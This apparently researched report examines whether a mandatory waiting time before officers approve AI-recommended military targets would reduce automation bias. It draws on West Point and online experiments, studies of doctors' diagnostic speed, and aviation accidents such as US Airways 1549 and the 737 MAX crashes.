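The most recent military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets used the shape of a pictured aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. Each cadet then received a second opinion, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random.

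In the easier rounds, the picture showed enough for a careful person to work out the answer. When the algorithm was wrong in those rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time. A comparison group of 702 people from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, did so about 18 per cent of the time. (The study also gives rates of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, but these seem to count the rounds with correct advice too.)

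Kahn and colleagues think military training and familiarity with AI may explain the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who can recognise the aircraft needs less advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly.

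The study provides little evidence about the effect of time. Participants had either ten or seven seconds for their first answer, but the researchers also obscured the pictures more in the harder rounds, and they report no separate effect of the time limit. The same is true of the original experiment, which Horowitz and Kahn ran with 9,000 adults (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). There, people changed their answers about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which could be due to the shorter limit, the obscured aircraft or tiredness, since the harder rounds always came last. In both studies, the limit applied before the advice appeared, so neither tested whether more time to consider the advice would have helped.

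### Making people wait

Earlier experiments did vary the wait. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reports a series of online experiments in which users judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it took longer to answer. Park and colleagues had in mind decisions such as parole, where a fast response may be less useful than a considered one. The delay came before the advice, so users could study the case before they had an answer to agree with.

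*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested a similar wait on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI advised them and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. In one version, workers waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion while the screen displayed a message that it was processing the image. In another, they answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. In a third, they had to click a button to see the suggestion.

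Psychologists call such measures cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes them as attempts to slow down or redirect a person's reasoning, and traces them to medicine and aviation, where checklists are a common example.

When the AI was wrong and its suggestion appeared at once, people chose the same wrong ingredient 64 per cent of the time and the right one 8 per cent of the time. With the forcing functions, they chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48 per cent of the time and the right one 27 per cent of the time. People who had no AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so the forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. These figures pool the three versions of the forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant difference between the versions,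 but so few people used each one that the 30-second wait could have been somewhat better or worse than the others.

Accuracy across all the questions hardly changed, at 56 per cent without the forcing functions and 57 per cent with them, even though people did much better when the AI was wrong. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72 to 67 per cent when the AI was right, so people who had to think harder probably rejected some good advice as well.

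Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, give a formula for this trade-off in yes-or-no decisions:

accuracy = r × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

Suppose a targeting program's recommendations are right 90 per cent of the time, and a forced wait lowers the share of wrong recommendations that officers approve from 60 to 45 per cent, but also lowers the share of right ones they approve from 98 to 95 per cent. In 1,000 recommendations, officers would approve 45 wrong targets instead of 60, but reject 45 valid ones instead of 18. The share of correct decisions by officers would fall from 92.2 to 91 per cent. The wait could still be worthwhile, because an officer can often return to a valid target later but cannot undo a strike on the wrong house.

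### Extra time after the advice

The first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues is closer to a decision floor, because the advice was on the screen from the start. They trained 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course from facts such as their absences and hours of study. The workers then saw 36 cases with an AI's prediction, for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds each, and could not move on early. The researchers had reversed a correct prediction in eight cases, so that a trained person had good reason to disagree.

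The workers disagreed with these planted errors 48 per cent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 per cent when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed about 10 per cent of the time, however long they had. The extra time seems to have made them better at noticing errors, rather than just more inclined to disagree.

This is the best experimental support for a decision floor, but it has a serious complication, because each period was a maximum as well as a minimum. Some people may have done badly at ten seconds because they ran out of time. A floor would not cause or fix that problem, since an officer is free to take longer. Only 15 of the 47 said they frequently used all the time they had. Each extra second added about one percentage point of disagreement, but the plausible range is wide, from 0.1 to 1.8 points. On the central estimate, five seconds would add five points, though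 the experiment tested nothing shorter than ten.

A second experiment, with 479 people, was less encouraging. The AI now had fewer facts about each student than the participants did, so they had a chance of correcting it. One group got 25 seconds for cases in which the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds for the rest. Another group got about 18 seconds for every case. When the AI was both wrong and unsure, the two groups did almost equally well: the group with 25 seconds was right 37.5 per cent of the time and the group with 18 seconds 36.4 per cent. People who worked for 25 seconds without any advice were right about 62 per cent of the time on such cases, roughly 25 percentage points more than either group that saw the wrong advice.

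Another group got the same 25 seconds and also learned that the AI's confidence was low. The group's accuracy rose to 43.8 per cent. Rastogi and colleagues cannot say how much of this came from the time and how much from the confidence label, because no group got the label without the extra time. The result suggests that a wait in a targeting program may work better if the screen shows the officer why a case needs extra time, which a countdown that is the same for every target does not do.

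The explanation also matters because people trust an algorithm less when it answers slowly, as Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans found in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (2020). They argue that people think prediction is hard for humans but easy for machines, so they don't take a machine's effort as a sign of quality. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment looked like slow processing, so some of its effect may have come from suspicion of the AI instead of closer attention to the photograph. Suspicion helps when the advice is wrong, but it also leads people to reject good advice. An officer who knows that the law has locked the approval button would have no reason to mistake the wait for slow processing.

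### Hurrying people

Other experiments made people hurry instead of wait. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had 316 online participants prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. Some participants saw two countdown clocks, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per patient, which they could exceed without penalty. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time and otherwise an inferior or wrong one.

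The table compares people who saw the advice before answering with people who answered first and could then change their minds. "Bad advice accepted" is how often they gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior.

| When the advice appeared | Clocks on screen | Average time per patient | Bad advice accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first answer | No | 76 seconds | 41% | 77% |
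| Before the first answer | Yes | 41 seconds | 59% | 74% |
| After the first answer | No | 79 seconds | 36% | 79% |
| After the first answer | Yes | 55 seconds | 44% | 76% |

Time pressure made people who saw the advice first much more likely to accept bad advice. The increase was smaller for people who answered before seeing it, and Swaroop and colleagues call that increase marginal. Accuracy fell by only about three percentage points in both groups, because most of the advice was good. Among participants without an AI, it fell from 66 to 51 per cent. A hurried person can therefore do better with imperfect advice than with none, which is a fair argument for giving officers the software.

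In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with clocks shown in every other block. People who had worked against the clock stayed fast after it disappeared. The researchers found no significant effect of the clocks on how often people accepted bad advice, perhaps because people kept hurrying in the blocks without them. An officer who has spent months approving a target every twenty seconds might likewise keep deciding in twenty seconds even when the law requires sixty.

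The effect of time pressure also depends on which part of the decision is rushed. Cao and others (2023), whose results Swaroop and colleagues summarise, separately shortened the time people had before giving their first answer and the time they had to reconsider it after seeing the AI's. Less time before the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, while less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less, presumably because they kept their first answer. A pause after the recommendation could therefore do harm in some cases, by giving someone who had been right more time to switch to a wrong answer.

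In a pathology experiment, time pressure slightly increased participants' agreement with an AI. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports average agreement of 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants were almost equally confident either way, so they may not have noticed that they were relying on the AI more. The agreement averages do not separate good advice from bad.

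### An idle wait and a busy one

A locked approval button makes the officer wait, but the officer may not use the time to study the target. A system can instead require the officer to do something, such as give an answer before seeing the machine's. In the alien experiment, people under time pressure who answered first took 14 seconds longer per patient than those who saw the advice at once, and accepted bad advice 44 per cent of the time instead of 59 per cent. Without time pressure, the difference was small and not significant.

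The benefit also depended on the person. Among participants who relied heavily on the AI, answering first raised accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent on hard puzzles done under time pressure. It slowed the others down without making them noticeably more accurate. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating. But each person's reliance on the AI was fairly stable through the session, and an army could test officers to find those who would gain most from answering first.

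None of these experiments compares a locked button with an equally long task after the recommendation has appeared, which is the comparison Congress would most need. The meal experiment comes closest because it included both a 30-second wait and a version in which people answered first, but its wait came before the advice. People could have used those 30 seconds to form their own opinion, whereas an officer under a five-second minimum has already seen the recommendation when the wait begins.

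Anchoring bias is one reason to expect a wait to work better when people use it to reach their own answer before seeing the machine's. They then have their own reasons to weigh against its suggestion, but they may still defer to it if they cannot check which answer is right.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed how easily this happens in a simulation of drone strikes. In the first of their two experiments, 135 people watched eight grey images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a humanoid robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot, which agreed or disagreed at random, had told them that it could be wrong and that the decision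 was theirs.

People answered before the robot did, and the image stayed on the screen for as long as they wanted to think. When the robot disagreed, they changed their identification 58 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 per cent, the average for first answers, to 54 per cent. Holbrook and colleagues did not vary the time, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of a delay. But looking at the image for longer would not have brought back the symbol, which had already disappeared. People who changed their answers had initially been less confident (49 out of 100) than those who kept them (66).

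The West Point cadets were better able to check the machine's advice than the participants in the drone simulation, because in the easier rounds they could compare the aircraft with a printed description of its features. An officer who sees only a roof and a confidence score is more like the drone participants, and would probably gain little from waiting longer or from answering before seeing the machine's advice.

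Answering first is also difficult to arrange in targeting, because the software often chooses what the officer looks at. An officer who sees a building's file in the queue already knows that the software has marked it as a target, even if the screen hides the score. One solution is to mix recommended buildings with ordinary ones and ask an analyst what each appears to be before revealing which ones the software selected. This would work in a planned campaign but not on the bridge of a destroyer. A simpler option would be to unlock the approval button only after the officer has typed the strongest reason to doubt the target.

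Officers may dislike being made to wait. In the meal experiment, people handled wrong advice worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. An army that chose a design by staff preference could easily pick the one that lets the most errors through. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* also warns that too much interruption can add to mental effort and reduce performance.

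### From paid volunteers to targeting staff

Targeting staff have training, colleagues and legal advisers, and they know that people may die if they are wrong. Online workers paid about ten dollars an hour have little reason to care whether they choose the right medicine for an imaginary alien. Even simulated killing seems to make people more careful, since participants in the drone simulation were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the targets as civilians. The cadets' results also suggest that future officers resist wrong advice better than other people their age. Staff might therefore make better use of a compulsory wait than the volunteers did, though they might also need it less if they already take their time over each file.

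There are equally good reasons to expect staff to do worse. In the experiments, the AI was wrong in a quarter of the meal questions and in about 42 per cent of the cases in the first student experiment, so an attentive person had plenty of chances to learn not to trust it. Israeli officers put Lavender's error rate lower, at about 10 per cent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people make more errors of automation bias when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen the software get the last fifty targets right has little reason to spend the next compulsory pause looking for a mistake.

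The experiments were also short. The West Point survey took a typical cadet 12 minutes, and the longest of the online studies took about 38. No participant faced the same delay hundreds of times a week. Someone who uses the pause to think on the first day may use it to open the next file by the second month. Only a trial lasting months, with real staff and realistic files, could measure how quickly that happens.

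The experiments also leave out orders from above. Volunteers could reject as much advice as they liked without having to explain a short target list to a superior. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an army's procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the resulting errors come from the organisation, not from individual bias. They make a similar argument about Gaza. Citing Washington Post reporting, they say early accounts of officers having only seconds to judge Lavender's suggestions were probably wrong, and that the army's use of the program reflected how much uncertainty its commanders would accept. Their claim about review times conflicts with what B. told +972 Magazine about his own reviews. If their account is right, a longer wait would have made little difference, because officers would still have been applying the threshold their commanders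 had set.

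## What does medicine show about time and accuracy?

Doctors are a better comparison for targeting staff than the volunteers in most experiments on machine advice, because they are trained, they work from images and incomplete records, and someone may die if they are wrong. Medical researchers have hurried doctors, told them to slow down and timed them at their own pace. Rushing doctors hard led to more mistakes in some experiments, but modest extra time usually did little good. These experiments tested the doctors' own judgement, so they show how time affects the way people read evidence, not how it affects their trust in a machine.

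### Reading scans at double speed

A radiologist looking for disease in a scan has a similar task to an analyst looking for weapons in drone footage. In a pilot experiment at a teaching hospital, researchers measured how long each of five radiologists normally took to report on a scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then read 12 scans at that speed and 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made 6 major misses in 60 scans (10 per cent) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (27 per cent) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed.

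The difference was statistically significant, but five people are too few to show how large the effect would be among radiologists in general. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that two critics, Muroff and Berlin, found a similar problem in many articles on reading speed, which studied only a few radiologists and a limited number of scans.

Speed seems to matter less in routine hospital work. *Computed tomographic colonography* analysed nearly 5,000 bowel scans and found that radiologists who spent longer on the scans they judged normal also found slightly more polyps (growths in the bowel). A 16 per cent increase in reading time, or almost five minutes on a normal scan averaging about 30 minutes, went with a 1 per cent increase in detection. A two-year study at a London teaching hospital, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when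 it comes to errors?* (2020), found that speed appeared to contribute less to errors than other human and technical factors.

These results are compatible with the pilot experiment. In routine work, some radiologists are quick because they are good, whereas the experiment made each person work at twice their normal speed. A general who demands twice as many targets from the same staff does much the same as the experiment. A minimum time per target would not prevent this if it were far shorter than the time officers normally take. A cap on each person's daily workload, like the limit on cervical smear slides, would address it more directly. Radiologists have also debated mandatory limits. One objection is that any limit would be arbitrary, and so no better than letting radiologists set their own pace.

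### Telling doctors that they are late

In *The Influence of Time Pressure and Case Complexity on Physicians’ Diagnostic performance*, Alqahtani describes an experiment that tried to hurry doctors without setting a time limit. Senior residents, doctors in the later years of specialist training, diagnosed eight written cases at a computer in Riyadh. After each case, half of them saw coloured bars suggesting that they were behind schedule, however fast they had worked. The bars barely changed their speed or accuracy.

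In a second experiment, published in 2016, Alqahtani and colleagues added written messages telling residents to speed up. This time the hurried group worked much faster and was much less accurate. A third experiment, published in 2018, also found that time pressure reduced accuracy. In the table, a score of 1 means every diagnosis was right, and a partly right diagnosis earns half a mark.

| Experiment | Residents | Seconds per case, hurried | Seconds per case, not hurried | Score, hurried | Score, not hurried |
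|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 37 | 144 | 156 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Second | 42 | 96 | 152 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Third | 75 | 86 | 182 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

In the second experiment, the hurried residents lost 37 per cent more marks than the others. One case was a man with a long history of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, who developed bloody diarrhoea after six days on an antibiotic. The correct diagnosis was a different inflammation that antibiotics can trigger, though it would be easy to blame his old illness. An officer has a similar problem when one line in a long file shows that a suspect's phone has changed hands.

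The hurried residents in the third experiment reported more stress and thought of fewer plausible alternative diagnoses. Time pressure may therefore limit the possibilities people think of, as well as their chance to check them. For example, an officer who never considers that the man on the screen might be the suspect's brother will not use a pause to check.

The residents in the second experiment could take as long as they liked, but false messages about the schedule were enough to make them rush. Although a decision floor would stop officers from approving a target too early, they would still face similar pressure if commanders kept demanding the same number of targets, because they would know they were behind.

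Alqahtani suggests that time pressure reduces accuracy most when a case is moderately difficult and the doctor moderately experienced. In the second experiment, the difference in accuracy was no longer statistically significant for the four hardest cases or for the more experienced half of the residents. But the researchers made these comparisons after seeing the main result, and the groups were so small that the comparisons could have missed a real effect.

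Reflection appeared to help more with complex cases in *Blink or think*, which used keystroke records from 500 residents who took an American certification exam in 2010. On average, they changed about 10 of their 80 answers, and changes from wrong to right were almost twice as common as the reverse. The net gain was at most about three questions in 80. The residents also chose which answers to reconsider, so a compulsory second look at every case might achieve less.

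### When quick answers are right

In *The relationship between response time and diagnostic accuracy*, Sherbino, Dore and colleagues (2012) found that quicker diagnoses tended to be more accurate, the opposite of what we should see if hasty thinking were the main cause of mistakes. They gave 25 written cases to 75 Canadian medical graduates who had just taken a national qualifying exam. The correlation between time and accuracy was −0.54, where −1 would mean that accuracy fell in a perfectly straight line as time increased and 0 that the two had no linear relationship. The pattern held in 23 of the 25 cases, and after the researchers accounted for the graduates' exam scores.

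This does not show that thinking for longer causes mistakes, because a doctor who recognises pneumonia can answer at once, while one who is baffled keeps thinking and may still get it wrong. The fastest graduates may also have simply been better at diagnosis. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, tested that explanation by comparing how long each person took on right and wrong answers. Their 117 residents averaged 115 seconds when they were right and 129 when they were wrong, so differences between people cannot be the whole explanation.

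An auditor who examined only the shortest reviews of proposed strikes might therefore miss many errors. Some quick approvals will involve clear cases, and some long ones will come from officers who could not understand the file but approved the strike anyway.

A trial that changes people's pace gives better evidence of what a delay would do. In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014), second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools diagnosed 20 cases each. The researchers told one group to be as quick as they could without making mistakes, and the other to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took 30 per cent longer over each case but was not significantly more accurate, and both groups got about 45 per cent right. *Disrupting diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and Ilgen, 2015) made a similar comparison with 152 residents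 and 46 emergency physicians. The slower group again did no better, while the experienced physicians were quicker and more accurate than the residents.

People given more time may not use it. In *Diagnostic Errors*, researchers gave one group of trainee oral and facial surgeons 15 minutes for a set of cases and another group 30. The average time per case rose only from 52 to 68 seconds, and the group with more time made no fewer errors. A minimum deliberation time would, by contrast, make officers wait, whether or not they used the extra time to deliberate.

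Newer studies have found similar results. *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning* found that time pressure made 39 emergency physicians work faster but did not significantly change how often they considered a blood clot in the lung. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The framing of the case did have a significant effect. A strike recommendation marked "94 per cent" may frame a target in the same way.

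*Expertise Related Changes in Resting‐State Functional Connectivity Patterns* found that specialists in digestive diseases were faster and more accurate than second-year medical students. The specialists took an average of 5.5 seconds to respond and were right 77 per cent of the time, while the students took 8.2 seconds and were right 62 per cent of the time. A five-second minimum would have had little effect on the average member of either group.

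The trials by Norman and Alqahtani may disagree because Alqahtani's hurried residents were under more pressure. Their instructions stressed speed six times and accuracy once, whereas Norman's quick group was told twice to be accurate. Norman's cases were also hard, which could have hidden the benefit of extra time if many residents lacked the knowledge to solve them at any speed.

### Haste or missing knowledge?

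These experiments stem from a dispute about why doctors make mistakes. Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, say that up to one in five emergency diagnoses may be wrong. Both sides of the dispute distinguish System 1 (fast, automatic recognition) from System 2 (slow, deliberate analysis).

On one account, diagnostic errors come mainly from biases in System 1, such as premature closure, in which a doctor stops at the first plausible diagnosis. The remedy is to slow down and check. On the other account, errors occur because the doctor doesn't know enough about the disease, and slower thinking cannot supply the missing knowledge. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, gives knowledge the central role. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) disputes that view and defends the importance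 of biases.

The dispute is hard to settle because, as *Teaching Critical Thinking* points out, doctors usually reason quickly, rarely write down the steps and may not be aware of them. We can't tell from a wrong diagnosis alone whether the doctor overlooked a clue or failed to understand it.

Knowing the outcome also makes it harder to judge whether a decision was sound. ICE Blog's *Diagnostic Reasoning*, written by researchers sceptical of the bias account, describes an experiment in which doctors judged colleagues' decisions in cases that could reasonably have gone either way. The share of judgements in which they found an error rose from 8 to 60 per cent when the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been wrong. The doctors did not agree on which bias was responsible. Anyone who audits strikes faces the same risk, so a second team should judge whether the evidence justified an approval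 before it learns who died.

Staal and colleagues tried to bias their residents. They first showed some residents a case with a particular diagnosis, hoping it would come to mind too readily when those residents met a similar case with a different cause. The method did not work well enough to support firm conclusions. The few errors that fitted the intended bias took 115 seconds on average, the same as correct answers, while other errors took 136 seconds. If larger studies confirm this, errors due to bias will be hard to find from review times, because they take as long as correct answers.

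Extra time helps more clearly when people can look up what they don't know. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered 16 clinical questions, first without help and then with a system for searching the medical literature. Without help, they got about a third right, roughly what they would have got by guessing among the three possible answers. With the search system, they got 41 per cent right under high time pressure and 65 per cent under low time pressure.

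This result fits both accounts, since participants could use the time to fill gaps in their knowledge as well as to reconsider their first impressions. An officer could fill similar gaps by calling the analyst who wrote the file, requesting older footage or asking an informant's handler about a name, each of which takes minutes or hours.

### When can people trust a quick judgement?

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years working through their disagreements about intuition and found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had studied its failures for much of his career, while Klein had studied its successes among people such as fire commanders. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, treats skilled intuition as a form of recognition. People develop it only if their environment contains reliable clues and they can learn those clues through long practice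 with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how.

Targeting partly meets the first condition. Kahneman and Klein count warfare, like poker, as an environment with reliable clues despite its uncertainty, because the best moves improve the odds even though they sometimes fail. They also cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists photo interpreters among the professions with real expertise and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly. Approving a strike can require both kinds of work. Recognising a rocket launcher in a photograph is photo interpretation, while deciding from phone records that a man belongs to an armed group is closer to intelligence analysis.

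An officer who is skilled at the first task may be overconfident about the second. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals often fail to notice where their expertise ends, and that confidence is not a reliable sign of being right. Among Staal's residents, average confidence had almost no relation to average accuracy. Letting officers decide for themselves when a target needs more time would therefore be a weak safeguard.

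The second condition is harder to meet. An officer who approves a strike on a house may never learn who was inside, so the hundredth approval may be no better than the first. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who felt patients' tongues to predict which of them would develop typhoid. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and made his predictions come true. An army that assumed every man killed in a strike was a fighter would give its officers similarly false confirmation.

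Air-defence crews can get better practice because a simulator can present hundreds of aircraft and missiles and immediately show which ones they misidentified. If the simulator resembles real combat, this practice makes a quick decision easier to defend on a ship under attack than in an office where officers review suspected militants. Those officers have more time but less reason to trust their first impressions. Planting false targets in their queue, as airports add images of weapons to baggage scans, would give them some of the missing feedback.

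Kahneman and Klein also give a reason to use the software. They cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared people's judgements with those of formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8. One advantage is that they apply weak clues consistently, whereas people do not. But Kahneman and Klein add that these methods need conditions that are unlikely to change in ways that make them obsolete. An enemy who learns what the software looks for will try to change those conditions, so the officer still needs enough time and information to notice anything unusual.

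### From written cases to live targets

Severe time pressure probably harms judgement about strikes as well, since it did so among trained people in two different demanding tasks. It is less certain that modest delays would also fail to help, because a written case does not change while a doctor thinks about it, whereas a live scene may. Watching for longer could therefore help more than a trial with written cases can measure.

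Most of the diagnostic studies also score all wrong answers equally, but in a strike, bombing a family home is usually far worse than postponing an attack on a weapons store. A pause that made officers more cautious could save civilians even if the officers got no better at telling homes from weapons stores. None of the diagnostic experiments measures this effect, because residents had to name a disease and could not decline to treat the patient.

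### A pause with something to do

Surgery has a compulsory pause called the time-out. Before the first incision, the team stops and confirms aloud the patient's identity, the operation and the part of the body to be operated on. The pause ends when the team has confirmed all three, so its length depends on how long the checks take. The team can easily verify the answers, for example against the patient's wristband and consent form.

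A surgical time-out is well suited to preventing an operation on the wrong knee, but it does not help the surgeon decide whether the knee needs an operation. During a similar pause before a strike, the people approving it could check whether the coordinates match the building in the file and whether anyone has confirmed in the past few minutes that the target is there. The second check addresses a failure described in accounts from Gaza, in which some bombs hit houses after the suspect had left. Neither check would reveal that a suspect had been wrongly identified as a militant.

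Prompts seem less effective for problems of judgement. *Diagnostic Errors* also tested checklists of possible diagnoses, and the trainees who used them did not make significantly fewer errors. A list can remind a doctor that a disease exists, but the doctor must still know how to recognise it.

Kahneman and Klein recommend a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure. Klein designed it for project teams, and it would need testing before an army relied on it. Before a planned strike, the staff could imagine that the bomb had killed the wrong man and list possible reasons. Someone might suggest that the target's brother had been carrying the phone, and an analyst could check. The exercise would take at least two minutes, 24 times as long as a five-second pause, so it would suit a planned campaign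 but not a crew facing an incoming missile.

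## What does aviation show about time and accuracy?

Unlike doctors diagnosing written cases, pilots often have to decide while their situation gets worse. An aircraft without engine power, for example, keeps losing height. Aviation therefore has different rules for different amounts of available time. Its accident reports record, often to the second, what happened when crews acted too late or too soon.

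### Acting from memory, from a list or from an earlier decision

An airline pilot who notices a fault first makes sure that the aircraft is under control. The crew then take any immediate actions, a few urgent steps that pilots often must memorise. One pilot then works through a checklist while the other flies. US Airways' handbook set out roughly this order, according to *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

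Acting from memory is fast, but stress makes people forget things. The NTSB cites NASA researchers who warn that attention narrows in an emergency, so procedures should rely on memory as little as possible. Some airlines and manufacturers have cut the number of steps that pilots must memorise.

Pilots make other decisions before anything has gone wrong. Before each take-off, the crew work out a speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, they brake; above it, they take off and deal with the problem in the air, because the aircraft might not stop before the end of the runway. The crew can respond almost at once because they have already decided what to do.

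A warship's crew could likewise agree in advance on when to fire at an approaching object, which is close to the "accelerated analysis" that Quéguiner accepts for sudden targets. But V1 works well partly because an instrument measures speed directly. The crew has no instrument that shows whether an aircraft is hostile, so following the rule can still lead them to fire at one that isn't.

### Thirty-five seconds over New York

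On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese about a minute and a half after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. The captain landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived.

The NTSB used a simulator to test whether the aircraft could have reached a runway. In eight of 15 usable runs, pilots turned immediately towards an airport and landed successfully. But these pilots knew what was about to happen, whereas a real crew would need time to recognise the loss of thrust and choose a course. The investigators allowed 35 seconds for this in one run, and the landing failed.

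One run is weak evidence, and nearly half of the 15 failed too. But that run probably failed because an aircraft flying away from the airport gets lower and further from the runway every second. A rule that made the captain deliberate for 35 seconds would probably have left him no chance of landing at an airport.

The captain did not rush into a final decision either. He told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because he would have had nowhere else to land if he had fallen short of the runway. He could still choose the river later. About a minute after hitting the birds he warned controllers that he might end up in the river, and more than a minute after that he told them that he would. The NTSB concluded that choosing the river gave the people on board the best chance of survival.

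The crew's checklist was less suited to the time they had. Airbus had written it for engine failures above 20,000 feet, and it ran to three pages. The crew finished about a third of it and never reached the part about landing on water. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart engines that were too badly damaged to recover.

In one step, he was supposed to switch an engine off and wait 30 seconds before switching it on again, so that air could clear the combustion chamber. That is reasonable at high altitude, but here it would have used up about a seventh of the time between hitting the birds and landing in the river. He waited only about ten seconds with the left engine. The captain also departed from the printed order by immediately starting the auxiliary power unit, a small backup engine, which kept the electricity and the aircraft's protection against stalling working.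 Software that enforced every wait and the order of the steps would have stopped both men from adapting the checklist.

The NTSB also cites Swissair flight 111 as an example of a checklist that was too long. In 1998, its crew noticed smoke from what became a severe fire. The checklist would have taken 20 to 30 minutes to complete, but the aircraft crashed about 20 minutes after they noticed the smoke. The NTSB wanted guidelines for shorter checklists, with "gates" that let pilots skip steps when time is short. For example, a crew flying below 3,000 feet might go straight to step 27.

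A decision floor could include a similar gate. If radar showed that an incoming missile would hit the ship in eight seconds, the software could unlock the approval button immediately and record the reason. The crew would not have to ask a commander for a waiver, and the minimum time would still apply when they considered a less urgent target. The gate would fail if the software misidentified an airliner as a missile, so auditors would need to check how often it opened and whether each opening was justified.

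### When pilots did not respond as Boeing assumed

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly adjusted the tail to push the nose down.

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the company assumed pilots would recognise the problem and act immediately. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed this assumption. Pilots could counter MCAS with switches on the control wheel, or stop it by turning two other switches to "cutout", which disconnected the motor that moved the tail.

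Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it simulated only the unwanted movement of the tail, not the sensor fault that could cause it. In the real flights, that fault also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots therefore had to work out which of several apparent problems to deal with first.

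Three crews faced this fault, and each responded differently:

- On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew countered several movements before the captain used the cutout switches. He turned the system back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew then adjusted the tail by hand and landed safely.
- On the flight that crashed, a different crew countered MCAS more than 20 times in about six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few movements.
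- The Ethiopian Airlines crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but still had to pull hard to keep the nose up. Flight data suggest that somebody later turned the system back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The second Lion Air crew had several minutes, far longer than any proposed minimum for a strike, but spent them fighting the controls. After each correction, MCAS waited five seconds before moving the tail again, which evidently did not give the pilots enough opportunity to find the cause.

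In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual that described the fault's effects and told pilots to leave the switches in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crash four months later showed that the revised instructions were not enough. In November 2020, the FAA allowed the aircraft to fly again with redesigned software that compares two sensors and activates only once for each event. The redesign made safety less dependent on the crew diagnosing the fault quickly.

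The NTSB had also asked the FAA to change how it checks assumptions about pilots. It said manufacturers should consider every alert that might accompany a fault, and the FAA should develop validated methods for testing whether people respond as expected. The Flight Safety Foundation quoted Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, as saying there was a "gap" between the assumptions and the crews' real experience.

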